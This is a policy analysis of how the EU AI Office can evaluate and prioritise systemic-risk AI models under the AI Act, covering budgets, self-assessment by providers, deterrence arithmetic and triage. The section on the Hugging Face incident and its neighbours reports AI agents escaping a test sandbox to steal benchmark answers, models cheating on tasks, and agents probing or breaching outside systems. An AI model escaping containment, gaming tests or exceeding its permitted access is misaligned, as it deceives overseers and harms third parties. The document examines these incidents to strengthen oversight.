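The Commission doesn't appear to have published the cost of a full evaluation or the number it plans to carry out. A rough estimate is still possible:

N = (S + M/w) / (H + C/w)

N is the number of evaluations a year, S is the number of hours the Office's staff can spend on testing, and M is the annual budget for contractors and computing. An outside expert costs w euros per hour. Each evaluation needs H hours of work and C euros of computing.

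The tender provides about €3 million a year if all six lots run for three years. Workshops, test-building and briefings will use much of this, so the middle case assumes that half goes to evaluations. It also assumes that ten people, probably about half the AI Safety unit's technical staff, work full time on testing, for 1,600 hours each.

In the middle case, a full evaluation covers four risk areas: CBRN, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation. Each area takes 600 hours, and arranging access, security and the final report takes another 600, for a total of 3,000 hours. Each area has 100 tasks, and the model attempts each task ten times at €30 per run, for a total computing cost of €120,000. Outside experts cost €150 an hour in all three cases. The hours and prices are illustrative assumptions, not published figures.

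| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office staff on testing | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Tender money for evaluations, per year | €0.75 million | €1.5 million | €2.25 million |
| Hours per evaluation | 6,000 | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Computing per evaluation | €240,000 | €120,000 | €60,000 |
| Full evaluations per year | about 2 | about 7 | about 21 |

The middle estimate of seven would cover a little over half of 12 new frontier releases a year, leaving no capacity for older models. It would cover one in eleven of the 77 models in Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026. The high estimate looks optimistic, because 1,500 hours is less than one person works in a year and would have to cover four very different subjects. Seven is probably also too high for the Office's first year, since the staff will have to build their methods and may have to argue with providers over access.

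The number of evaluations the budget covers depends heavily on the price of computing. If longer tasks raise the cost of a run from €30 to €300, computing alone costs €1.2 million per evaluation, and the middle case's €1.5 million pays for only one. Falling computing prices could offset some of this increase. The implementing regulation doesn't specify who pays for the computing when the Commission orders access. If the provider supplied it free, the middle estimate would rise to almost nine evaluations.

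On these assumptions, hiring more staff would allow more evaluations than a larger tender. Ten additional testers would cost the Commission about €1 million a year and allow about four more evaluations, while another €1.5 million for contractors and computing would allow between two and three. But the Office can sign a contract faster than it can fill ten technical posts, and contractors bring specialists, such as biosecurity experts, it might never manage to recruit.

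## Reliance on providers' own assessments

The AI Office has the resources for only a few full evaluations a year, so for most models it relies on what the provider tells it. The AI Act is designed this way. Under Article 55, the provider tests its model and assesses the risks, and the Office checks the provider's work.

A provider is well placed to assess its model before the Office does. It has the model months before anyone else, knows what data went into it and employs the people who understand it best. It can test early versions during training and fix problems before release. If the Office had to complete its own tests first, every launch in Europe would have to wait for a unit of about 40 people. Assessment by the provider also keeps responsibility with the company that profits from the model.

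A drawback of relying on a company's own assessment is that the company has an interest in the result, because a finding of unacceptable risk delays a product it has spent heavily to build.

### What the provider decides

The Code's safety chapter, published in full on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, sets out the detailed rules. It requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories make most of the important judgements about each risk themselves.

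A provider starts by setting risk tiers, which are levels of dangerous capability. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The Code of Practice doesn't specify where to set the tiers, so two providers could set them at quite different levels and both comply.

The company also decides how much risk is acceptable. It must explain its criteria and include a safety margin, in case its tests miss something, its safeguards fail or the model improves later. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. If the risk is unacceptable by the company's own criteria, the company must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model until it has fixed the problem. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that setting the criteria in advance limits how far a company can adjust them to suit a result. A company can still loosen its criteria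 by updating its framework, but it must tell the Office how and why.

The Code requires companies to test their models with "at least state-of-the-art" methods. It lists examples, from question sets to studies with human volunteers, but leaves the choice to the company. Testers must try to bring out everything the model can do, and at least match what a relevant attacker could get out of it. They must also reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. The company can express the resulting risk as a number or as a word such as "moderate".

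A company must test whether its safeguards withstand deliberate attempts to get around them, but here too it decides how much resistance is enough. These safeguards might include filtering dangerous requests, training the model to refuse them, or limiting access to vetted users.

Independent outside evaluators must also test the model unless it is "similarly safe or safer" than a qualifying reference model, or the company searched early and still failed to appoint anyone qualified. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of such a search. The company must then treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty and justify its absence in the model report.

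This second exception could become common because few people can test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, and several companies may want them in the same month. The company also judges who is qualified, so the Office would be wise to ask who applied and why the company turned them down.

The Code's objectives state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act (Samwald et al.). The Office can therefore accept that a signatory did everything in the Code and still find the signatory's assessment inadequate.

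### Forecasts of risk tiers

The Office can also influence these judgements before companies make them, for example through the Signatory Taskforce, its forum with the companies that have signed the Code. In 2026, the Taskforce discussed the forecasts that companies must give of when their models will reach a higher risk tier.

The Code allows a forecast to be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and requires it to include its assumptions and uncertainties. Companies may also use surveys and estimates that they produce together. If one company expects to reach a tier in "early 2027" and another gives a 30% chance of reaching it by June, the Office cannot easily compare the two forecasts, particularly if the companies define the tier differently. An agreed format would solve part of this problem without dictating any company's conclusion.

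However, if every company relies on the same joint forecast and it is wrong, they will all be caught unprepared at the same time. The Office needs its own view of where the technology is going. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter doubted that it had one. They wrote that urgent deadlines left nobody at the Office with the job of following frontier AI, and recommended a separate foresight unit.

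### A worked example: cyber offence

The Code defines this risk as enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by making them much easier to carry out. Suppose a company sets three tiers:

1. The model speeds up work that a skilled attacker could already do.
2. The model lets someone with little training carry out attacks that normally take a specialist.
3. The model can attack a well-defended organisation largely by itself.

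The company decides that it can safely release a tier 2 model with filters but lacks adequate safeguards for tier 3. It prepares 100 tasks on isolated practice networks and sets the threshold for tier 3 at 50 completed tasks. With its safeguards switched off, the model completes 38. The company adds a safety margin of 10, which brings the score to 48, and concludes that the model is in tier 2. It then tests its filters, finds that they work well enough and releases the model.

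This assessment could comply with the Code and still reach the wrong conclusion. With 100 tasks, the margin of error from chance alone is about 9.5 percentage points at 95% confidence. That uses up almost the whole safety margin and leaves very little room for the possibility that the testers didn't bring out the model's full capabilities. If a better-equipped team could get the model to complete five more tasks, its score plus the safety margin would be 53, and the company's own rule would put it in tier 3. The model would also be in tier 3 if the company, which also chose the threshold, had set it at 45 tasks instead of 50.

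The Office can check some of these claims from documents, but others require access to the model.

| The company's claim | What documents can show | What needs access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| The tiers are in the right place | Whether they are measurable, and how they compare with other companies' tiers | Little, because this is mainly a judgement |
| The model completed 38 tasks | How the company scored the test, and samples of the runs | Whether a repeat gives the same result |
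| Testers brought out its full ability | The time, tools, staff and computing they had | Whether another team gets a higher score |
| The filters work | Their design and the company's own test results | Whether new attempts get past them |
| No qualified outside evaluator was available | The public call, the applications and the reasons for rejection | Nothing |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | Whether the decision follows the company's own criteria | Whether the facts behind it are right |

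In its model report, a company must include all relevant test results, a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It must also name foreseeable conditions under which its case for release would fail.

Five samples are too few to find most errors. If a software fault spoiled 10% of the runs, five random samples would have a 41% chance of including a spoiled run, and fifty would have a 99.5% chance. The Code entitles the Office to ask for more samples, which takes little effort and requires no access to the model.

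### The Hugging Face incident

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how one of these tests went badly wrong in July 2026. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said that the agents responsible were its own. They ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model.

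OpenAI was measuring how well the models could carry out cyberattacks. It switched off the usual safeguards, as a thorough test requires, and confined the models to an environment without internet access. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test.

The Act calls for providers to run tests of roughly this kind, so the assessment itself can be dangerous. The incident also casts doubt on the reliability of test scores, because a score based on stolen answers does not measure the intended ability. Arnold and Llerena note that METR had found only months earlier that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. A provider can therefore mislead the Office by honestly reporting scores that its model obtained by cheating.

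Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's leading members on AI, complained to The Next Web about learning of a security incident "from a corporate blog". The Commission seems to have known earlier. According to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a Commission official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told the Commission about their incidents before the incidents became public. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirms that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. Both accounts may be right, and in both the information came from the companies.

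OpenAI published a 38-page technical report on 26 August, after working with METR and Redwood Research as outside investigators, according to MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026). This is considerably more than the public is usually told. However, a Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), says other security experts found that OpenAI staff had noticed unusual communication between agents in May and June and let training continue. It says OpenAI left this out of its report. If so, the report omitted information a regulator would want, even though outside investigators were involved.

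OpenAI has signed the Code, which commits it to reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. It is less certain whether the Act required OpenAI to report the incident. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes a dispute over whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model reaches the market, and that the duty to report incidents relates to market access. Huxiu adds that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible was internal and never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

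In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) think that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The Commission has several arguments that this one was. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, took part. If OpenAI built the secret model on the same pre-training run as a released one, the Commission's guidelines would treat the two as a single model. Article 2(8) also doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions, although the Act's definition of such testing seems to describe planned trials rather than accidents.

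These arguments are much weaker for a model that a company trains from scratch, uses only for research and never sells. Such models may be the ones the Office most needs to know about. Arnold and Llerena expect that companies' internal models will usually be more capable than their public ones and will sometimes have fewer safeguards, and they think the gap may grow.

American law might not have helped either. California, New York and Illinois require companies to report "critical safety incidents", but three of the four categories of incident require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face breach clearly meets that test.

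OpenAI may not have reported two incidents involving its agents. In one, the agents made about 18,000 posts on a German-language wiki over two months. The Next Web, citing Reuters, says OpenAI filed a report on this incident, but Euractiv says it didn't. Euractiv also says OpenAI filed nothing about an incident in May involving RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers say the agents looked for a security flaw to exploit there. OpenAI says the agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it couldn't confirm the researchers' claim.

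Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly. A narrow reading is easy because the Act doesn't settle how serious an incident must be, and nobody has shown that the wiki episode caused measurable harm. Under the Code, a near miss can also oblige a company to update its model report, but the company judges whether the near miss is serious enough.

Outside researchers revealed both the wiki and RubyGems incidents. Self-reporting can't work if a company doesn't notice what its agents are doing or decides that it isn't serious. In September, OpenAI disclosed further cases of unexpected model behaviour and announced an internal framework for reporting such cases faster. The framework should help, although OpenAI wrote it itself.

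### Judgements that look technical

Martino Lena, writing in Tech Policy Press in November 2026, argues more broadly that companies present choices about values as if they were technical findings. The Code specifies when a company must disclose something but largely lets the company decide what is relevant and how to describe it. Better science can't settle some of these choices, because reasonable people disagree about what "harmful" means or when a test is conclusive.

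In the cyber example, the company measured the number of completed tasks, 38, but chose the figure of 50. A reader who sees both numbers in the same table could easily mistake the 50 for a measurement. OpenAI's decision to count GPT-6 Astra's refusals as successes raises the same problem. OpenAI disclosed the decision, but Martino Lena objects that nothing marked it as a choice between two kinds of error.

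She wants the next version of the Code to include her proposed public list of such choices. Companies would have to explain their choices but could still choose as they liked. The Office could then see which companies were consistently more lenient than others, and challenge them.

This seems a good idea, particularly for an office that can't repeat many tests itself. Comparing 15 companies' answers to the same question takes much less work than evaluating 15 models. Companies' lawyers might settle on the same safe phrases, and the Office would have more to read. But Martino Lena understates what already exists. The Code requires companies to justify their risk tiers and acceptance criteria, as she acknowledges, and to explain in detail why they went ahead. The main thing missing is a common structure for the answers.

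### What keeps providers honest

The Office's first safeguard against unreliable self-assessments is the threat of a fine. Christoph notes that companies risk one if they give incomplete or misleading information. Article 101 appears to cover answers to formal requests, but not everything in a model report under a voluntary code. The Office can close this gap by formally asking a company to confirm the most important statements in its report.

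Fines work best against false statements of fact, such as a company telling the Office that its model completed 38 tasks when it completed 58. It is harder to act against a company that sets a generous threshold and discloses it, because the Commission would have to show that the assessment itself fell short of Article 55.

The Commission also tries to reduce the risk providers take by reporting honestly. Its template for incident reports makes clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal.

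Whistleblowers can reveal information that the Office might not think to request. The Code mentions protection from retaliation only as an example of what a "healthy risk culture" might include. Employees must therefore rely mainly on EU whistleblower law, which may be of limited use to someone working in San Francisco.

Outside evaluators provide another check, including after a model's release. Signatories must give an adequate number of them free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model counts as similarly safe or safer. Signatories may not punish evaluators for publishing their findings if the evaluators follow certain rules, and normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. But each company writes the criteria for choosing its evaluators. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic has promised would go further,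 because they would be free to publish what they found, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*.

### How much checking is enough

Suppose a company can gain something by hiding a bad test result. If it cares only about money, it will report truthfully when:

c × d × F > G

Here c is the chance that the Office checks the model, d is the chance that a check finds the problem, F is the fine, and G is the gain from hiding the problem.

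For example, a company with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million. Hiding the result lets it avoid a delay that would cost €30 million. In this example, the Office carries out seven full evaluations a year, the middle estimate from the previous section, and chooses the models at random. Each evaluation has a 50% chance of finding the problem. The turnover, the cost of the delay and the 50% chance are illustrative.

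| Models above the line | Chance of a check | Chance of getting caught | Expected fine at the maximum | Expected fine at a tenth of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 21% | 10.6% | €64 million | €6.4 million |
| 77 | 9.1% | 4.5% | €27 million | €2.7 million |
| 165 | 4.2% | 2.1% | €13 million | €1.3 million |

If a company expects the maximum fine, it does better by reporting the result honestly when there are 33 models, but slightly better by hiding it when there are 77. The incentive to report honestly disappears at about 70 models. With 165 models, the Office would need to run 17 evaluations a year to restore it, and couldn't raise the fine instead because the law caps it. If the company expects only a tenth of the maximum fine, it does better by hiding the result in all three cases.

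The expected fine depends heavily on the company's size. Alphabet's maximum fine is about €9 billion, so its expected fine would be roughly €190 million even with 165 models. For a company small enough to face the €15 million maximum, a €30 million gain would exceed the fine even if detection were certain, though few companies of that size would gain so much from one release.

Real companies also have other reasons to be honest. They can lose customers and staff in a scandal, and the Commission can restrict or recall a model. The Office can also choose which models to check instead of picking them at random, so a company that has reason to expect extra attention is much more likely to be checked.

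If there is a separate 5% chance that a whistleblower or researcher reveals the hidden result, the total chance of getting caught with 165 models rises from 2.1% to 7.0%. The expected fine rises to €42 million, which makes honesty the more profitable choice again. These outside sources add more to the chance of detection than all seven evaluations, and their contribution need not shrink as the number of models grows. This is a strong argument for funding a good whistleblower channel.

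Spot checks on documents also make efficient use of staff time. Suppose staff spend 40 hours on each check, requesting extra samples from a single test and comparing them with the reported score. The 3,000 hours needed for one full evaluation would cover 75 checks. If each check had only a 10% chance of finding a hidden problem, the 75 checks would give a 4.5% chance of catching a problem in any given model out of 165, compared with 0.3% for one more full evaluation. That is 15 times the deterrence for the same staff time, before counting the evaluation's computing costs. But spot checks only work on tests that the company has run. Staff would have to test the model itself to find a dangerous ability that nobody at the company looked for.

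## Choosing between frontier and trailing models, and the risk of spreading oversight thin

The AI Office can fully test perhaps seven models a year, so it has to choose which models to test, whose documents to read closely and whose answers to take on trust. The main choice is between frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability available, and trailing models, which used more than 10^25 FLOP in training but are now well behind. As trailing models accumulate, they could take staff time away from frontier models.

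### What the law lets the Office choose

Article 55 places the same duties on providers of all systemic-risk models, whether a model came out last week or in 2024. Releasing a model as open source doesn't reduce those duties. According to the European Commission's FAQ, providers of open-source models can skip some documentation and needn't appoint an EU representative, but only if the model poses no systemic risk.

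The Office has much more freedom than the providers. None of the articles on its enforcement powers requires it to run a minimum number of evaluations or to inspect each model regularly. Even after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel, the Office only has to decide whether to act.

EU competition law gives some support for setting priorities openly. In *Automec v Commission* (1992), the EU's General Court held that the Commission could rank competition complaints by importance and didn't have to investigate each one, as long as it examined them carefully and gave reasons for any it dropped. The same reasoning would probably apply to complaints under the AI Act. A provider under investigation couldn't defend itself by pointing to a rival that the Office had not investigated, because EU courts don't let a company benefit from someone else's unpunished breach. But the Office still needs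 reasons for its choices that a court would accept.

### The "similarly safe or safer" rule

The Code of Practice already includes a form of triage. A provider can do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which has been through the full risk assessment and whose report the Office has received. The provider compares the two models separately for each systemic risk. The new model qualifies only if the provider foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm and knows of no difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. It must also score no higher than the reference model, give or take a negligible amount, on quick benchmarks relevant to the risk.

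If a company has fully assessed a large model and then sells a smaller, cheaper version that meets the conditions, it doesn't have to find outside evaluators for the smaller model, give them free access after release or update its report every six months. The Office then has less to read about a model that is unlikely to behave unexpectedly.

The rule depends on quick benchmarks, which can miss an unusual ability. It also requires detailed knowledge of the reference model, so companies will mostly compare new models with their own. A newcomer whose first model is two years behind the frontier has nothing to compare it with and must complete the whole process, while an established company can use the shortcut for a model close to its best. The Office may therefore end up with its longest reports on some of the least dangerous models it supervises, although more scrutiny of an unfamiliar company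 makes sense.

The Code similarly lets a signatory skip its security measures for a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. There is little point in closely guarding a model's weights if a thief could download a better model for free.

### More trust for signatories

The Commission has also told companies that signing the Code will affect how closely it watches them. Christoph notes that it promises signatories more trust and warns other providers to expect more requests. The Commission added that it would treat signatories as acting in good faith if they couldn't carry out every commitment immediately.

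This saves time, because signatories send documents in a known format and the Office doesn't have to work out whether some other method of compliance is adequate. It also gives companies a reason to sign. Christoph thinks the incentive will work only if the Office visibly treats signatories differently from non-signatories.

A signature is a poor guide to risk, though. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed, and they make many of the most capable models. Meta hasn't signed, but its Llama 3.1 405B is far less capable. If the Office focused mainly on companies that hadn't signed, it would often be examining the less dangerous models. Signing also hasn't protected any company from formal requests after a serious incident, since OpenAI and Anthropic both received them in October 2026.

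### Signals the Office could use

**Compute** is the earliest signal available, because it comes with the notification. Llama 3.1 405B used about 8% as much compute as Grok 4, the largest known training run. But training methods keep improving, so a new model can outperform an older one that used far more compute. Compute is useful for deciding which upcoming models to ask about, but much less useful for ranking those already on the market.

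Benchmark results measure more directly what a model could do in the wrong hands. The Office should look at results for each risk separately, because an average can hide a model that is unusually strong in one area, such as Anthropic's Mythos. It should also look at how well a model works by itself. The European Commission says a model's autonomy and tool use can be decisive when the Commission designates a model below the compute threshold.

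**Users.** The Act already treats the number of users as relevant to systemic risk. Under Annex XIII, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, defines a model's reach as the number of people who interact with it directly. It proposes that providers above certain thresholds report monthly user numbers, including people who use a chat interface and people who connect their own software to the model. This would give the Office a regular measure of reach with little effort, though providers can't count the people who run downloaded copies.

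Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't take them back. The Office's only good chance to influence an open-weight release is therefore before it happens. The provider of a closed model can still add a filter or switch the model off after release.

**Safeguards.** Two equally capable models can differ greatly in how easy they are to misuse. Staff can compare safeguards on paper, but only testing shows whether they work. Safeguards are therefore better suited to choosing among the ten models that look most worrying than to sorting all 165.

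Real incidents are strong evidence, but they arrive late, and relying on them favours companies that don't look for them. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a security test. The model had found information online and guessed login details that it treated as part of the exercise. A company that never ran such a test, or never checked the logs, would have had nothing to report. The Office should give more weight to incidents that outsiders discover than to those a company reports itself, or companies will learn to report less.

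### Three models ranked

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B show how these signals can conflict. The table scores each from 0 to 3, where 3 means the most reason for scrutiny. The scores are rough judgements and leave out compute, because the figures for Astra and Kimi K3 aren't public, and it isn't certain that Kimi K3's total exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

| Signal | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
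|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Users in the EU | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Open weights | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Weakness of safeguards | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Provider's recent incidents | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Sum** | **10** | **8** | **7** |
| **Capability × sum of the rest** | **21** | **12** | **6** |

Adding up the scores makes Llama look almost as worrying as Kimi K3, which is hard to believe of a model from 2024. Open weights and weak safeguards only matter if the model can do something dangerous. Multiplying by capability accounts for this, and lowers Llama from 70% of Astra's score to less than a third without changing the order.

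Kimi K3's position is the least certain. If further tests showed that it matched the frontier models and Moonshot had one minor incident, the model's score would rise from 12 to 21, the same as Astra's. The Office would therefore learn more from another test of Kimi K3 than from another test of Llama.

Multiplying by capability gives the wrong answer for one group of harms, because a model doesn't have to be advanced to cause them. Röttger and colleagues are concerned with biases that do little damage in one conversation but add up across millions, such as leaning towards one political side or repeating gender stereotypes. They write that "reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes", but also that such harms are almost certainly happening already. Finding these biases takes different methods from finding a model's ability to design a weapon, so the Office would do better to keep a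 separate, shorter list of the most widely used models.

### The case for watching trailing models

Older models often have weaker safeguards, and if a model's weights are open, anyone can remove its safeguards. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 chat models, including the largest, with one graphics chip and less than $200 per model. A provider that reports good results for its filters is describing the model as released, before anyone else has modified it.

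A model can also improve after release without a new pre-training run if users give it better tools, let it work longer on each problem or train it a little further (fine-tuning). *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) found that most of the techniques it surveyed improved benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. With a gain equivalent to five times the training compute, Llama 3.1 405B could perform on some tasks like a model trained with 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, more than a third of Grok 4's total.

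Newer models already include many of these techniques, so adding them probably improves a model less than it did in 2023. Still, the law does little to regulate such improvements when outsiders make them. A modifier normally becomes a provider only by using a third of the original compute, and these techniques need far less. An outsider could therefore make a model considerably more dangerous without anyone having to report it to the Office.

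Journalists, security researchers and the UK's AI Security Institute pay attention to frontier releases, but few people are likely to test a two-year-old model that a hospital or bank still uses every day. If the Office also ignores the older model, its problems may go unnoticed until they cause a failure.

### How much danger a trailing model adds

The opposing argument is that an older, weaker model adds no danger if an attacker can easily get a stronger one, because someone seeking help with a cyberattack will use the best tool available.

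The model that matters is the best one an attacker can use freely, which may not be the best in existence. Suppose a closed frontier model can complete 80 of 100 cyberattack tasks with its safeguards off, but filters and account bans hold an attacker to 20. An open-weight model from the year before completes 38 with its safeguards removed. The attacker will choose the older model because it completes 18 more tasks than the restricted frontier model. The older model adds nothing if another developer then publishes an open-weight model that completes 55, or if the frontier model's filters fail and the attacker can use that model to complete 60.

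Most trailing models are unlikely to add much risk of misuse. A closed model adds little risk as long as its safeguards are at least as strong as those of more capable models. An open model adds risk mainly while it is the most capable open model, or the best at a particular task.

How long that lasts depends on how quickly open-weight models follow the frontier, and they have been following closely. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed o1, and it scored about as well as o1 in mathematics and coding. Epoch AI estimated in November 2024 that the best open models had lagged by 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. In October 2025, using a broader index, it put the average lag at about three months. In July 2026, according to The Next Web, developers ranked Kimi K3 above both GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 on a blind coding leaderboard. A model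 at that level is hardly trailing, although developers' coding preferences are weak evidence of what it could contribute to biological weapons.

At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months for task length, a model three months behind the frontier can handle tasks a little over half as long as a frontier model can, and one a year behind can handle tasks about a tenth as long.

This supports giving little attention to old models, but not to new open-weight ones. The skill needed to break into a hospital network doesn't rise just because frontier models have improved. If a closed model first reaches that level in January and an open one follows in April, April may be the more dangerous month, since from then on anyone can use the ability without safeguards. The Office should watch much more closely for the first open-weight model to reach each dangerous level than for the tenth.

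### Does growth in numbers weaken frontier oversight?

The workload example from earlier in the report is one way to test this. With 40 providers, 165 models and 12 new frontier releases a year, the work came to 66,750 hours. If the Office had only 20 people for it, they could supply 32,000 hours, just enough for the smaller case of 15 providers and 33 models. The Office would have to cut more than half the work, and the effect on oversight would depend on which work it cut.

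| Hours available for each | Full need | Equal cuts | Frontier protected | Frontier and 15 established providers protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New frontier release | 1,500 | 719 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Established provider | 600 | 288 | 172 | 600 |
| New provider | 600 | 288 | 172 | 75 |
| Model on the market | 150 | 72 | 43 | 19 |

If the Office cuts the time for every job equally, each gets about 48% of what it needs, and a frontier release gets 719 hours instead of 1,500. Staff then examine the frontier about half as closely, even though it hasn't changed, because there are more models elsewhere.

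If the Office protects its frontier work, which takes 18,000 hours, it has 14,000 hours left for other work that needs 48,750, or about 29% of the time required. Each model on the market then gets around 43 hours a year, roughly one working week. In the last column, the Office also gives the 15 established providers their full time, which leaves 5,000 hours for everyone else. Each new provider then gets 75 hours, barely enough for the Office to read its safety framework and ask a few questions.

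So more models don't have to weaken oversight of the frontier, but some other companies must then get less oversight. In the last column, new companies lose the most, and they are the ones the Office knows least about. That would be a bad result if one of them unexpectedly became a leading developer, as DeepSeek did.

The Office has time to examine some trailing models closely. Giving ten of them their full 150 hours would take 1,500 hours, the same as one frontier release. A first look at all 165, at ten hours each, would take 1,650 hours, about 5% of capacity. Without that first look, the Office would have to guess which ten to examine in full.

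Protecting frontier work is harder in practice than it looks in the table. An incident with an old model can't wait until staff finish reading about a new one, and a lawyer who handles complaints can't simply switch to testing biological risks. Each interruption takes the best people away from what they were doing, which will often be frontier work. The Office could limit this by assigning a fixed group of staff only to frontier models, but everyone else would then wait longer for answers.

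A rise in frontier releases would be worse than a rise in trailing models. Sixty frontier releases a year would need 90,000 hours of review. If the 20 people did nothing else, each release would get only 533 hours, which is less than it would get with 12 releases a year and all reviews cut equally. Ranking older models would not solve this, so the Office would have to rank the frontier releases themselves and decide which ones are different enough to need a full review.

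### The record since August 2026

Axel Voss wrote in a December 2024 op-ed in European Business Review that "most capacity will be needed to govern the most advanced models". The Office seems to agree, judging by its public actions. It sent its August 2026 requests to a wide group of companies, but its most serious steps since then, starting with the formal requests of October, have concerned OpenAI and Anthropic.

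The follow-up questions also focus on frontier models. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked both companies about the incidents and about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. In November, the AI Office briefed the Act's advisory forum on new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. At least some of its staff are therefore tracking the direction of the technology, which the experts behind the Code's safety chapter doubted in 2025.

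By early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Act exempts research, but Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

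Trailing models don't seem to have distracted the AI Office. Even if each of the 30 or so replies to the August requests took 40 hours to read, the total would be about 1,200 hours, less than the time needed for one frontier release in the example. Lawyers would also do much of that reading, since many of the questions were about copyright.

Google disclosed its Gemini incident three weeks before the October requests, yet public accounts of those requests mention OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies but not Google. The Office may be dealing with Google informally. If it isn't, treating Google differently from Anthropic is hard to justify on grounds of risk, because their incidents were similar.

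Voss's complaint is mainly about speed. According to Uuk, he said in September 2026 that the Commission's working methods don't suit a technology that changes this fast. Haberler's *AP'li Voss, AB Komisyonunun yapay zeka güvenlik risklerine yanıt veremediğini söyledi* (2026) reported on 25 September that he found President von der Leyen's annual speech inadequate on the subject. He also wants more attention to who is liable when AI causes damage. Liability would help an office with few staff, because injured companies could go to court without waiting for the Commission to act.

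The Commission responds that it now has the powers and is using them. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI companies in September to "get their house in order" and said the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore", Cornelißen reports. Virkkunen said in October that the Commission was ready to take "all necessary steps", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

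Both sides have a point. OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, and four and a half months later the Commission was still reading the company's replies. By then, the best models could handle tasks more than twice as long as in July, by METR's measure. Yet the Commission had no power to compel answers until August, and its pace is normal for a new EU law. Christoph points to the Digital Services Act, whose main duties took effect in August 2023. He notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months and fined nobody in the first year. The X case opened that December, so an AI Act case opened in December 2026 would match that pace. But the Commission didn't fine X until December 2025. If an AI case took as long, the models in question would be several generations old when it ended.

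Outside groups want the Office to go further with the companies it has already selected. According to Uuk, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urged EU leaders in an open letter in November to back up the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The groups also want the EU to be able to verify providers' claims about compute and test results. This is reasonable, since choosing the right companies achieves little if the Office can't check their answers.

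It may not become clear whether the Office is spreading its oversight too thin until August 2027, when the transition period for older models ends. Until then, the Office can leave many of them alone without much criticism.

### A precedent from banking supervision

The EU already has a formal system for this kind of problem in banking. Since 2014, the European Central Bank (ECB) has directly supervised the euro area's most important banks, which number a little over 110 and hold more than 80% of banking assets. National authorities supervise roughly 2,000 smaller banks. Broadly the same rules on capital and risk apply to both groups, just as Article 55 applies to all systemic-risk models.

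A 2013 EU regulation sets out which banks count as "significant". A bank can qualify by having more than €30 billion in assets, or through its importance to a national economy, its business across borders or a rescue with European public money. The ECB normally also includes the three most significant banks in each country, whatever their size. A bank usually leaves the group after meeting none of the criteria for three years in a row.

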